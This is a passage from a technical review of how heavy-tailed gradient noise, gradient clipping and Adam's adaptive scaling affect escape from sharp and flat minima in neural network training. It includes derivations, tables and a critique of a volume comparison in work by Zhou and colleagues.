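Heavy tails have much less effect on selectivity, which is $(a_f/a_s)^\alpha$, the ratio of the widths raised to the power $\alpha$. For parabolas cut off at equal heights, this equals $(h_s/h_f)^{\alpha/2}$. At $\alpha=1$ that is the same square-root preference as under uniform Gaussian noise. If the sharp basin has ten times the curvature of the flat one, selectivity is 3.2 under uniform Gaussian noise and 5.6 at $\alpha=1.5$. Şimşekli and colleagues show that the long-run shares of time in two neighbouring valleys have the same ratio, so in this example the flat basin gets 85% of the time at $\alpha=1.5$, compared with 76% under uniform Gaussian noise.

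Şimşekli and colleagues object to Gaussian models because the barrier height dominates the escape time, which would make SGD prefer deep minima to wide ones. They extend the objection to Gaussian noise that varies with direction and position, but it is weaker there. When the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the exponent for leaving a parabola cut off at distance $a$ is $Ba^2/\eta$, and the width $a$ is the only property of the basin in it. Both theories can therefore produce a preference for wide basins, but the strength of that preference differs. Escape time grows as a power of the width under heavy-tailed noise and exponentially in the square of the width under Gaussian noise.

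If the loss has several valleys, a long jump can also pass over a neighbouring valley and land in one farther away. Under Gaussian noise the path has to cross every ridge in between.

The formula extends to many dimensions. The model of Şimşekli and colleagues gives every parameter an independent Lévy motion with the same $\alpha$. Two such motions never jump at the same instant, so a long jump changes only one parameter, and escape depends on the distance to the edge along a single coordinate. The escape rates for separate coordinates add. With a million coordinates of equal width, escape would be a million times faster than with one, and at $\alpha=1.5$ the basin would have to be 10,000 times wider to restore the original escape time. Taken literally, the model implies that a large network is very hard to keep in any basin unless the noise in each parameter is extremely small.

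### From the SDE to actual steps

Nguyen and colleagues ask how small the learning rate $\eta$ must be for SGD to behave like the jumping SDE. They add a little Gaussian noise to the heavy-tailed noise because their proof compares the probabilities of whole paths, which requires it. They show that, apart from error terms that vanish as $\eta$ shrinks, the chance that SGD stays within distance $a$ of the minimum for $K$ steps lies between the chances that the SDE stays within a slightly smaller and a slightly larger distance for a time $K\eta$.

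The theorem's conditions are strict. The gradient may grow no faster than roughly the 0.7th power of the distance, so a parabola qualifies only within a bounded region. The growth exponent must also lie between $\frac12$ and $\alpha/2$, so the theorem covers only tail indices above 1. The largest permitted learning rate falls as the dimension or the time covered increases, and doubling that time eventually requires a learning rate at least seven times smaller. The theorem therefore shows that the continuous result carries over in the limit, but not that a learning rate of 0.1 is small enough for a network.

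Their simulations are consistent with this. On the loss $\frac12\|x\|^2$ with artificial noise, they treated the average escape time at $\eta=10^{-10}$ as the true value and found that the error grew steadily with the learning rate. They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST to at least 90% accuracy and measured how long SGD took to move a distance of 1, using batches of 10 and no added noise. The error again grew with the learning rate, and it grew faster in wider and deeper networks, so larger networks need smaller steps to keep the error small. These experiments test the error from taking discrete steps, but not whether a network's escape time grows as the width to the power $\alpha$, and SGD can move a distance of 1 without leaving a basin.

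### Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed

Şimşekli and colleagues measured the tail index in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their estimator uses the way stable variables add up. It splits a long list of numbers into blocks of $K_1$, sums each block, and compares the typical size of the sums with that of the single numbers:

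$$\frac1{\hat\alpha}=\frac{1}{\log K_1}\Big(\text{mean}\log|\text{block sum}|-\text{mean}\log|\text{single value}|\Big).$$

The estimator was very accurate on simulated α-stable numbers. Its estimates for the networks were all far below 2, at 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks wide enough to perform well. Larger batches did not raise the index.

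Early in training, the tail index of one nine-layer network fell for about 1,000 steps. When it reached its lowest value, the accuracy suddenly dropped and then recovered. Şimşekli and colleagues interpret this as a jump, though they could not tell whether it led to a different basin or elsewhere in the same one.

The weakness is that they pooled the noise values for every parameter and every batch into one list, which treats the noise in different parameters as draws from one distribution. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama object that noise which is Gaussian in every parameter, but much stronger in some than in others, will also look heavy-tailed after pooling.

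For example, suppose the noise in every parameter is exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in 1% of the parameters and 0.01 in the rest, and each block of 1,000 parameters contains ten of the noisier ones. The logarithm of the typical block sum is 1.16, and the mean logarithm of the individual standard deviations is $-4.56$. Their difference divided by $\log1000=6.91$ is 0.83, which is the estimate of $1/\alpha$, so $\hat\alpha=1.2$. A larger batch scales down all the Gaussian noise by the same factor, which cancels out of the estimate. Uneven Gaussian noise would therefore produce both the low index and its failure to rise with the batch size.

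Xie, Sato and Sugiyama made both measurements on a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Pooled over parameters, the histogram resembled Lévy noise. When they measured the size of the whole noise vector for each of many batches, the histogram resembled Gaussian noise for batches larger than about 16. They found the same in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The second measurement is the relevant one, because escape depends on how the noise varies from one step to the next. But a histogram shows rare values poorly, and a step that happens once in 10,000 batches could cause an escape without being visible in it.

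Formal tests give less support to the Gaussian model. Panigrahi and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, drew 1,000 batches at regular points in training, projected each noise vector onto 1,000 random directions and ran two standard normality tests on each projection. A random projection mixes all the parameters, which tends to make the result look more Gaussian, so a rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) summarises their finding that the noise behaves like Gaussian noise early in training with batches above 256, but is not Gaussian in general. The 2019 summary paper itself concludes that SGD noise is neither Gaussian nor Lévy.

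The α-stable model also fits some layers better than others. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a longer follow-up to the work of Şimşekli and colleagues, tested the fit on separate layers. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the noise as a whole looked strongly α-stable, apparently because the first layer dominated the total, while the noise in some hidden layers was very far from α-stable. With 512 neurons per layer, the hidden layers fit the model better.

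*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) measured the share of weights in each layer of AlexNet and a residual network whose gradient noise passes a normality test. Some weights had neurons that were switched off, so they received the same noise from every batch, and the test counted them as Gaussian. The shares therefore overstate how Gaussian the noise is.

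The same paper argues that the noise variance must be finite because image data are bounded. For any fixed training set, the noise at given parameter values is also bounded, because there are only finitely many possible batches. The noise therefore cannot be truly α-stable, but escape by a single jump is still possible, since it requires the power law to hold only for jumps up to the width of the basin.

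In the two-basin example with uniform noise, the gradient of a single example has a standard deviation of 3.2 and the batch size is 100. To push SGD out of the sharp basin in one step, a single example would need a gradient about 32 times that standard deviation, or about 100 times to push it out of the flat basin. The dispute is therefore about whether a few examples have gradients that large, which none of these tests measures directly.

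Recent measurements on language models mostly favour heavy tails, but several of them share the weakness of the early ones.

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) trained a small GPT-style model on web text, sampled the noise across different batches and found it heavy-tailed. It estimated the index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues. It also found that the size of the noise rises in proportion to the size of the gradient.
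- *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimated the index separately for each weight matrix of a language model with 287 million parameters. In one group of matrices the estimates lay between about 1.18 and 1.27, and they differed between groups. The paper pooled the entries within each matrix and calls its estimate descriptive.
- *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model on 1.4 billion tokens of text and describes its measurements as consistent with an index of about 1.5.

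Estimating the tail index separately for each weight matrix removes the differences between layers, but not those between weights in the same matrix, where curvature is also very uneven. A matrix can therefore have an estimated index of 1.2 even if the noise in each of its entries is Gaussian.

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids pooling. At five points during the fine-tuning of a model, it computed one error size per batch of four examples, over 1,239 batches from a set of science questions and 420 from another dataset, and fitted a distribution with infinite variance to the squared sizes. It compared the real values only with simulated values in the same range, so the match could not test the tail beyond that range. The batches were also much smaller than those for which Xie, Sato and Sugiyama found Gaussian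 noise.

For image networks with batches of a hundred or more, the evidence favours noise with finite variance that is not exactly Gaussian. For language models, heavy-tailed noise is more plausible, but nobody has yet shown single steps long enough to escape a basin. Heavy tails in the distribution of parameter positions would not show that the noise is heavy-tailed, because noise that grows with the loss produces a power law in the positions even when each step is Gaussian.

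### Clipped jumps

Many training runs use gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step. Clipping matters most for heavy-tailed noise, because it prevents a single long jump from taking the parameters out of a wide basin. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) shows that SGD then leaves through the smallest number of long jumps that can reach the edge, and that between jumps it behaves almost as if there were no noise. The result requires only that the tail of the noise falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, up to slowly varying factors, so the noise need not be α-stable.

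Suppose clipping limits each step to a length $b$, and the nearest edge of a one-dimensional basin is at a distance $r$. Escape then needs

$$J=\left\lceil\frac rb\right\rceil$$

long jumps, where the brackets mean rounding up. A long jump happens in any given step with a probability of order $\eta^\alpha$. After the first, the gradient takes about $1/\eta$ steps to pull the parameters back, so the next long jump has to arrive within that time, which has a probability of order $\eta^\alpha\cdot\eta^{-1}=\eta^{\alpha-1}$. Each further jump costs the same factor. The chance per step that a successful sequence begins is $\eta^{\alpha}\cdot\eta^{(J-1)(\alpha-1)}$, and therefore

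$$\text{steps to escape}\sim\frac{1}{\eta^{\,1+J(\alpha-1)}}.$$

With $J=1$ this is $1/\eta^\alpha$, as without clipping. The exponent rises with the number of jumps $J$, so escape times from basins of different widths differ by a power of the learning rate, whereas without clipping they differ only by a fixed factor. The table applies this to the two-basin example at $\alpha=1.5$.

| Longest step $b$ | Jumps needed, sharp and flat | Exponent of $1/\eta$, sharp and flat | Growth in selectivity when $\eta$ falls tenfold |
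|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | none |
| 0.2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 3.2 times |
| 0.12 | 1 and 3 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 10 times |
| 0.06 | 2 and 6 | 2.0 and 4.0 | 100 times |

Because $J$ is a whole number, clipping separates two basins in this way only if they need different numbers of jumps. With $b=0.2$, edges at 0.22 and 0.38 both take two jumps to reach. In many dimensions $J$ can be smaller than $r/b$ suggests, because the gradient may move the parameters closer to some part of the edge in the time between jumps.

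Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, extend the result to noise whose distribution changes with the position of the parameters, as gradient noise does. They also simulate a one-dimensional basin whose nearest edge is 0.64 from the minimum, with $\alpha=1.2$. The predicted exponent is $1.2$ without clipping and $1+0.2J$ with clipping, where $J$ is the number of jumps needed to escape. Limiting each step to 0.28 makes three jumps necessary, so the exponent is 1.6. Average escape times over 20 runs at each setting followed the predicted lines. At a limit of 0.28 and a learning rate of 0.001, some runs had not escaped when the simulation stopped at 50 million steps.

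Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, prove a related theorem for landscapes with several minima. If clipped SGD can reach every basin from every other through escapes that each use the fewest possible jumps, then the share of time it spends in the basins that take the most jumps to escape approaches 100% as the learning rate goes to zero. Without clipping, SGD keeps returning to all the minima and spends a fixed share of its time near each.

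One simulation used a function with four minima. In two of the basins the nearest edge is about 0.2 from the minimum, and in the other two it is more than 0.6 away. With steps clipped at 0.5, SGD can therefore leave a narrow basin in one jump but needs two to leave a wide one. SGD started in a narrow basin and ran ten times for 10 million steps each, with $\alpha=1.2$ and $\eta=0.001$. With heavy-tailed noise, clipped SGD spent almost all its time in the wide basins, while unclipped SGD also spent a good deal of time in the narrow ones. With Gaussian noise, SGD stayed in the basin where it started, with or without clipping.

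This preference is much stronger than that of unclipped heavy-tailed noise, but it takes time to appear. The run must last on the order of $1/\eta^{1+J(\alpha-1)}$ steps, where $J$ is the number of jumps needed to escape the widest basins. At $\alpha=1.5$, $J=3$ and $\eta=0.001$, that is about 30 million steps before any constant factor. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit $b$ on the length of the whole step, whereas standard clipping limits the gradient before the optimiser multiplies it by the learning rate. A fixed gradient limit $c$ gives $b=\eta c$, so reducing the learning rate also raises the number of jumps needed, and the theorem does not cover that case.

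Wang and Rhee do not rely on natural gradient noise being heavy-tailed, which they call a matter of ongoing debate. Their training method estimates the noise by comparing a small batch with a large one, multiplies it by a random factor with a tail index of 1.4, adds it to the gradient and clips the step. They compared this with ordinary SGD on three image tasks, with small batches of 100 and five runs per method. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, test accuracy was

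- 74.5% for ordinary SGD,
- 74.2% for SGD with clipping alone,
- 40.1% for SGD with the added noise alone, which was highly unstable, and
- 76.2% and 75.5% for two versions of SGD with both.

On all three tasks, clipping alone made almost no difference. Wang and Rhee expected this, because clipping has little effect if steps are rarely long enough to reach the limit. The result is indirect evidence that the natural noise in these networks did not produce such jumps.

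The added noise usually led to flatter minima, as measured by how much the training loss changes under small random changes to the weights. On the SVHN dataset of house numbers, this measure fell from 0.041 for ordinary SGD to 0.002 or 0.003. But on CIFAR-10, one of the two versions ended in a sharper minimum than ordinary SGD (0.060 versus 0.039) and still had higher accuracy.

Wang and Rhee also alternated Adam steps with clipped heavy-tailed steps when training wide residual networks. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. The added steps followed a batch gradient without Adam's scaling, so each was partly an ordinary SGD step. Wang and Rhee did not compare this method with Adam alternated with plain SGD, so the gain could come from the SGD steps, the extra batches or the jumps.

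## The heavy-tailed argument that Adam escapes later

The single-jump formula describes SGD. Zhou and colleagues extend it to Adam and conclude that SGD leaves the same basin sooner, which they say is why SGD ends in flatter minima and generalises better. They prove a theorem that relates each optimiser's escape time to the rate of jumps long enough to leave the basin, then argue that such jumps are more common for SGD than for Adam. The theorem needs strong assumptions, and the comparison relies on an incorrect volume formula. With the correct formula, the same argument implies that Adam escapes sooner.

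### The model and the theorem

For SGD, Zhou and colleagues use an SDE with Lévy motion and let the noise differ between directions:

$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\varepsilon\,\Sigma\,dL^{\alpha}_t,\qquad\varepsilon=\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Each coordinate of the Lévy motion has scale 1, and the matrix $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks the noise in each direction. For Adam, the running average $m$ replaces the gradient, and a diagonal matrix $Q$ with entries $\sqrt{\hat v}$ divides both the drift and the noise:

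$$d\theta=-\mu_t\,Q^{-1}m\,dt+\varepsilon\,Q^{-1}\Sigma\,dL^{\alpha}_t,\qquad dm=\beta_1(\nabla L-m)\,dt,\qquad dv=\beta_2(g^2-v)\,dt.$$

The factor $\mu_t$ corrects the bias of $m$ early in training, and $g$ is the batch gradient.

The rates in this SDE do not match Adam's. The SDE moves $m$ towards the gradient at a rate of $\beta_1=0.9$ per unit of time, but each Adam step moves $m$ a fraction $1-\beta_1=0.1$ of the way. At $\eta=0.001$ one unit of time contains 1,000 steps, so the rates should be 100 for $m$ and 1 for $v$. With a rate of 0.9, the SDE averages the gradient over about 1,100 steps instead of ten. The theorem also assumes $\beta_1\le\beta_2\le2\beta_1$, which holds for 0.9 and 0.999, but 100 and 1 violate the first inequality. The proof uses that inequality only to control the bias corrections, which soon fade, so the error can probably be fixed.

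Malladi, Lyu and colleagues point out in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) that nobody has proved that a Lévy SDE tracks Adam. They prove that their own SDEs do, but only for noise without heavy tails. Zhou and colleagues rely instead on a simulation, using a network with 784 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. They compared ordinary SGD and Adam with versions that used the full gradient plus artificial heavy-tailed noise, and found similar loss and accuracy curves. No jumps appeared in these runs, so the simulation did not test the jumps on which the argument depends. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be because such a small network has no very sharp minima.

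To state the theorem, take the minimum as the origin and suppose that the parameters are there when a jump $y$ arrives. The optimiser turns the jump into a displacement proportional to $Q^{-1}\Sigma y$, where $Q$ is the identity for SGD. The escape set contains the jumps that, once scaled in this way, land outside the basin $\Omega$:

$$\mathcal W=\{y:\;Q^{-1}\Sigma\,y\notin\Omega\}.$$

Let $m(\mathcal W)$ be the rate of jumps in this set, as a multiple of the rate of jumps longer than 1. For small $\varepsilon$ the mean escape time is then

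$$\bar\tau\approx\frac{\alpha}{2\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}\,m(\mathcal W)}.$$

In one dimension, with noise scale $\sigma$ and edges at distance $a$, $m(\mathcal W)=(\sigma/a)^\alpha$, which gives back the formula for SGD. The theorem in fact covers the whole distribution of escape times. For every $u>-1$,

$$\frac{1-\rho}{1+u+\rho}\;\le\;\mathbb E\!\left[e^{-u\,\tau/\bar\tau}\right]\;\le\;\frac{1+\rho}{1+u-\rho},$$

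where $\rho$ goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. An exponential distribution gives exactly $1/(1+u)$, so in this limit the escape times are memoryless.

The proof extends the one-dimensional argument that a single long jump causes the escape. After a long jump that stays inside the basin, the parameters return to the minimum in a time of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the wait for the next one grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Every long jump therefore has the same small chance of ending outside the basin.

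As written, the proof gives jumps of size $\|y\|$ a density of $1/\|y\|^{1+\alpha}$. That is correct in one dimension, but in three or more it makes the rate of long jumps infinite. The theorem still makes sense in higher dimensions if the coordinates jump independently, as in the model of Şimşekli and colleagues.

A more serious restriction is that the loss must be strongly convex throughout the basin, with a curvature of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. This assumption fails near a saddle, where the loss curves downwards in one direction, so it cannot hold all the way to the edge of a smooth basin. It also fails wherever the loss is flat in some direction. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, asked whether the results survive at such degenerate minima, which heavily over-parameterised networks usually have. Zhou and colleagues answer that $\mu$ only needs to exceed a small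 power of $\varepsilon$, so that the parameters can return to the minimum before the next long jump. They concede that the analysis fails for smaller $\mu$, but add that gradient methods provably cannot escape such basins, and do not need to, because these basins often generalise well. However, trained networks typically have near-zero Hessian eigenvalues at sharp minima too, so this limitation also applies to the basins that SGD is supposed to leave.

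For Adam, the argument also requires $\sqrt v$ to stay between fixed bounds and the running average to point broadly along the gradient. The same reviewer asked for a proof that these conditions hold. Zhou and colleagues replied that they usually do but that this is hard to prove. They plotted the relevant quantities for a four-layer network with 20 units per layer, and the quantities stayed within bounds.

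### Flatness as the size of a basin

Zhou and colleagues call a minimum flat if its basin is large, as judged by a measure that increases with volume, so that asymmetric valleys count as flat. Under this definition, premise 2, that SGD leaves sharp basins sooner than flat ones, is close to true by construction. Few jumps can leave a large basin, and the theorem makes the escape time inversely proportional to the rate of those jumps. Experiments still have to show that networks in large basins generalise better.

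Volume is also a poor guide to the escape rate in the theorem. Suppose that $\alpha=1$, that the noise has scale 1 along both of two axes, and that jumps lie along the axes. The escape rate is then proportional to the sum of one over each half-width. A round basin with half-widths of 0.1 has a rate of $10+10=20$. A long valley with half-widths of 0.01 and 10 has ten times the area, but its rate is $100+0.1$, about five times higher, because SGD escapes quickly through the narrow direction. Zhou and colleagues introduced the definition by volume to explain why SGD settles in asymmetric valleys, but their theorem predicts that SGD soon leaves them.

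A reviewer also objected that the experiments did not test the relation between basin size and escape time. In response, they simulated the SDE for SGD on the function

$$f(x)=\min\!\left(x^2,\;a(x-1)^2\right).$$

The loss has minima at 0 and 1, and a larger $a$ makes the basin around 1 narrower. Each run started at 1 and lasted 2,000 steps, with 1,000 runs for each of three values of $a$. The last column of the table gives the average escape time we would expect among runs that escape if escape times followed a memoryless law with the same share of escapes.

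| Basin | $a$ | Distance to the nearer edge | Runs that escaped | Reported mean steps | Mean steps under a memoryless law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 0.003 | 100% | 122 | – |
| B | 500 | 0.043 | 65.6% | 457 | 825 |
| C | 150 | 0.075 | 10.1% | 1,898 | 980 |

As predicted, fewer runs escaped from wider basins. The barrier height was between 0.85 and 0.99 in all three basins, so the result fits a theory in which width matters. But curvature changed along with width, so the test cannot separate the effect of flatness measured by volume from that of flatness measured by curvature.

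The sizes of the effects fit less well. If escape is memoryless and a share $p$ of runs escapes within $T$ steps, the mean escape time without the cap is $\bar\tau=-T/\ln(1-p)$, and the runs that escape take $\bar\tau-T(1-p)/p$ steps on average. This average cannot exceed half the 2,000-step cap, or 1,000 steps, yet the reported figure for basin C is 1,898. The figure for C may include the failed runs, counted as 2,000 steps each, which would give 1,897. However, the same convention would give 1,229 for basin B, where the reported figure is 457.

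The shares of escapes imply that, without the cap, the mean escape time would be about 1,900 steps for B and 18,800 for C, about ten times as long. Under the theorem, escape time grows as the width to the power $\alpha$. The escape times for A and B imply that $\alpha$ is about 1.05, so C should take about twice as long as B. Even $\alpha=2$ would predict only three or four times as long. The simulation therefore supports the ordering of the basins but not the power law.

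### Adaptive scaling and the volume comparison

The theorem applies to both optimisers, so any difference between them must come from $m(\mathcal W)$ or $\varepsilon$. Zhou and colleagues argue that Adam escapes more slowly because its adaptive scaling evens out the noise, its averaging of gradients lightens the tails, and its learning rate is smaller. They work out the effect of adaptive scaling by comparing volumes.

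They treat the basin as a parabola with Hessian $H$, cut off at the barrier height $\Delta L$. The jumps that fail to take SGD out of it satisfy

$$y^{\top}\Sigma H\Sigma\,y<2\Delta L,$$

and for Adam $Q^{-1}\Sigma$ takes the place of $\Sigma$. They set $\Sigma=C_1/B$, where $C_1$ is the noise covariance for a single example, and estimate that Adam's scaling cancels it, leaving $Q^{-1}\Sigma\approx I/B$. The two sets of failed jumps are then

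$$\text{SGD: }\;y^{\top}C_1HC_1\,y<2B^2\Delta L,\qquad\text{Adam: }\;y^{\top}H\,y<2B^2\Delta L.$$

Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $H$ and $\zeta_i$ those of $C_1$, and suppose the two matrices share eigenvectors. Zhou and colleagues take the volume of Adam's set of failed jumps to be proportional to $\prod\lambda_i$ and that of SGD's set to $\prod\lambda_i\zeta_i^2$. They take $\prod\zeta_i^2$ to be far below 1 because only a few of the $\zeta_i$ are large. SGD's set would then be much smaller than Adam's, and SGD would escape sooner.

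The volume formula is wrong. The set $y^{\top}Ay<c$ extends a distance $\sqrt{c/a_i}$ along the direction with eigenvalue $a_i$, so a small eigenvalue makes the set longer. Its volume is proportional to $\det(A)^{-1/2}$, not to the product of the eigenvalues. The correct ratio is

$$\frac{\text{volume of SGD's failed jumps}}{\text{volume of Adam's failed jumps}}=\prod_i\frac1{\zeta_i},$$

which is far above 1 under the same assumption about the $\zeta_i$. In one dimension with $\lambda=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $c=1$, Adam's set is $|y|<1$ and SGD's is $|y|<10$. SGD needs a jump ten times as long because its noise is ten times weaker. None of the three reviewers raised this point.

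When every $\zeta_i$ is below 1, Adam's set of failed jumps lies inside SGD's. Every jump that takes SGD out of the basin would then also take Adam out, whatever the distribution of the jumps, and at equal learning rates Adam would escape sooner. When every $\zeta_i$ is above 1, the opposite holds. If some are above 1 and some below, comparing the volumes of the two sets does not show which optimiser escapes sooner, because jumps of different lengths have very different probabilities.

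A further problem is that $\Sigma$ stands for two different things. In the SDE it multiplies the Lévy motion, so it must be a noise scale, which behaves like a standard deviation. The volume comparison uses it as a covariance, which behaves like a variance and is infinite for any $\alpha$ below 2. The estimate $Q^{-1}\Sigma\approx I/B$ depends on confusing the two. Dividing a variance by a standard deviation leaves a standard deviation, which varies across coordinates as much as SGD's noise does. If $\Sigma$ is a noise scale throughout, its entries roughly equal those of $Q$, because $\hat v$ averages the squares of the same batch gradients. Adam's noise then has a scale of about 1 in every coordinate, and SGD's is unchanged.

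This example uses the consistent reading with $\alpha=1$, jumps along single coordinates, a Hessian of $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ and a barrier height of 0.5, which puts the edges at distances of 0.1 and 1. SGD's noise has a scale of 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the gentle one, while Adam's has a scale of 1 in both. The escape rate is proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the sum, over the two directions, of noise scale divided by distance to the edge. At equal learning rates, the sum is $1/0.1+0.01/1\approx10.0$ for SGD and $1/0.1+1/1=11$ for Adam. The table also varies the overall size of the noise and the learning rates.

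| SGD's noise scales | SGD, equal $\eta$ | Adam, equal $\eta$ | SGD, $\eta=0.1$ | Adam, $\eta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.01 | 10.0 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| 4 and 0.04 | 40 | 11 | 4.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 and 0.0001 | 0.10 | 11 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The noise is equally uneven in every row, but either optimiser can escape faster. The overall size of the gradient noise determines which one does, because SGD's steps grow with it and Adam's do not.

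Uneven noise does help SGD when the total amount of noise is held fixed. In the first row, SGD's noise is concentrated in the steep direction and its rate is 10. Spreading the same total evenly over the two directions, with a scale of 0.505 in each, would lower the rate to 5.6. This comparison is between two versions of SGD, and it doesn't carry over directly to Adam, because Adam's scaling changes the amount of noise as well as its shape.

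Adaptive scaling has a clearer effect on selectivity than on speed. If the noise scale grows as the square root of the curvature, as it does when the covariance is proportional to the Hessian, then at equal barrier heights SGD's escape rate is proportional to $h^{\alpha}$ and Adam's to $h^{\alpha/2}$. In the two-basin example at $\alpha=1.5$, SGD would stay 32 times longer in the flat basin than in the sharp one, and Adam 5.6 times longer, whatever the overall size of the noise. Heavy-tailed noise thus points towards the "less selective" form of premise 3, which Xie and colleagues derive for Gaussian noise, but gives no general support for the "slower" form.

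Slower escape is not a fault in itself, either. *Rethinking Adam* (2021) builds on the same kind of SDE and concludes that its variant of Adam stays in a fairly flat basin longer than Adam does.

### Averaging and the learning rate

Adam steps along a running average of gradients, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this smooths out occasional huge values, giving the noise lighter tails. This can't happen under their own noise model, because averaging α-stable noise changes its scale but not $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, the noise in a single averaged gradient has 0.36 times the original scale. But the average also spreads each gradient over later steps, with weights that add up to 1. If Adam's scaling of the step stayed fixed, a huge gradient would therefore still move the parameters by its full length, about two thirds of it within the first ten steps.

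Averaging lightens the tails of noise with finite variance, but it would do the same for SGD with momentum. A reviewer pointed out that people normally use this version of SGD, and that its SDE resembles Adam's more than plain SGD's. Zhou and colleagues replied with that SDE, which is Adam's with $Q$ set to the identity. They accept that Adam and SGD with momentum then have the same tail index, and attribute the difference between them to the escape sets, and so to the volume comparison. The reviewer raised the paper's score but still found the treatment of momentum insufficient.

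The remaining reason is the learning rate, for which Zhou and colleagues give typical values of 0.01 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam. The number of steps to escape is proportional to $\eta^{-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha=1.5$ a tenfold smaller learning rate means about 32 times as many steps. But the two learning rates are in different units, because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size before multiplying it by the learning rate, and SGD doesn't. In the last row of the table above, Adam's learning rate is a hundred times smaller than SGD's, yet its escape rate is slightly higher. In the other two rows, the smaller learning rate makes Adam much slower to escape. Whether Adam is slower in practice therefore depends on the size of the gradient noise in the network and on how people tune each learning rate, which the theory does not determine.

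The same reviewer read the paper's first figure as showing tail indices below 1, and objected that the theorem implies a large learning rate speeds up escape, whereas in practice a small one does. Zhou and colleagues replied that $\alpha$ is above 1 in most cases, and that a larger learning rate makes escape easier because the steps are longer, as other work had found. They are right about the learning rate, because the number of steps to escape falls as the learning rate rises for every $\alpha$.

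If the index were below 1, the noise would have no mean, so a batch gradient would no longer estimate the full gradient. Zhou and colleagues also advised the reviewer to look at the trend in $\alpha$ rather than its exact value, which estimation error easily affects. Since the escape time contains $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, such errors make it hard to work out actual escape times from their measurements.

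### Adam's steps have a limit

The theorem uses the value of $Q$ at the minimum to scale every jump. In Adam, the gradient that causes a jump also enters $v$ before the step, so a huge gradient increases the number it is divided by. Zhou and colleagues treat the randomness in $v$ and the jumps of the Lévy motion as independent, which removes this effect from their model. They also assume that $\sqrt v$ stays below a fixed bound, although $v$ averages squared gradients, which are unbounded in their noise model.

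Kingma and Ba give the length of Adam's step when one gradient arrives after a long run of zeros. It is

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}=\eta\,\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}}\approx3.2\,\eta$$

at the default settings, however large the gradient is. A gradient that is enormous compared with ordinary noise produces almost the same step. Several large gradients in a row can push further. After a long run of zeros, ten equal gradients give a step of about $6.5\eta$, so Kingma and Ba's figure is not a limit for every history.

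Akrout and Tweed (2021), in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*, prove one that is. For any sequence of gradients,

$$\frac{m_t^2}{v_t}<\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_2-\beta_1^2}\cdot\frac{(1-\beta_1)^2}{1-\beta_2},$$

which at the defaults limits each step to about $7.3\eta$. Steps approach this limit when the gradients grow by 11% at every step. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) derives a similar bound in continuous time, which depends on neither the loss function nor the network's architecture.

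After one huge gradient, Adam keeps moving in the same direction while $m$ decays. Without any pull from the loss, the steps add up to at most about $32\eta$, or 0.032 at the default learning rate. The edges in the two-basin example are 0.1 and 0.32 from the minima, so no single gradient can take Adam out of either basin. With fixed scaling, a gradient 100 times the usual noise would move Adam by 0.1, just far enough to reach the edge of the sharp basin, but because $v$ responds to the gradient, the total movement is about 0.03.

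This limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the combined movement can be much longer if one batch produces huge gradients in many coordinates at once. That does not happen in the model with independent coordinates.

The fixed-scaling SDE therefore overstates Adam's jumps, and real Adam should take longer to escape by jumping than the theorem implies. This supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion, but through a different mechanism. They mention that Adam's scaling has a clipping effect, but only to explain why Adam does well when gradients explode, which their analysis leaves out. If the limit on Adam's steps works as clipping does for SGD, it should make escape from wide basins especially slow, and so make Adam even more likely to end up in them in the long run. Slower escape would then mean a sharper final minimum only if the run were too short for Adam to leave narrow basins.

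Other work on Adam's scaling is consistent with this argument but doesn't settle the question of escape. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) compares how reliably the two optimisers reach small gradients. If a run may fail with probability $\delta$, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ steps shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\delta T}$ for Adam, up to logarithmic factors, but no faster than $1/(\delta\sqrt T)$ for SGD. At $\delta=0.01$, the dependence on $\delta$ multiplies the bound by 10 for Adam and 100 for SGD. Adam's advantage comes from using the squared-gradient average to scale its steps. The limit equations for Adam in *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) account for the accumulated squared noise, but they have not yet been extended to Lévy noise.

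### The network experiments

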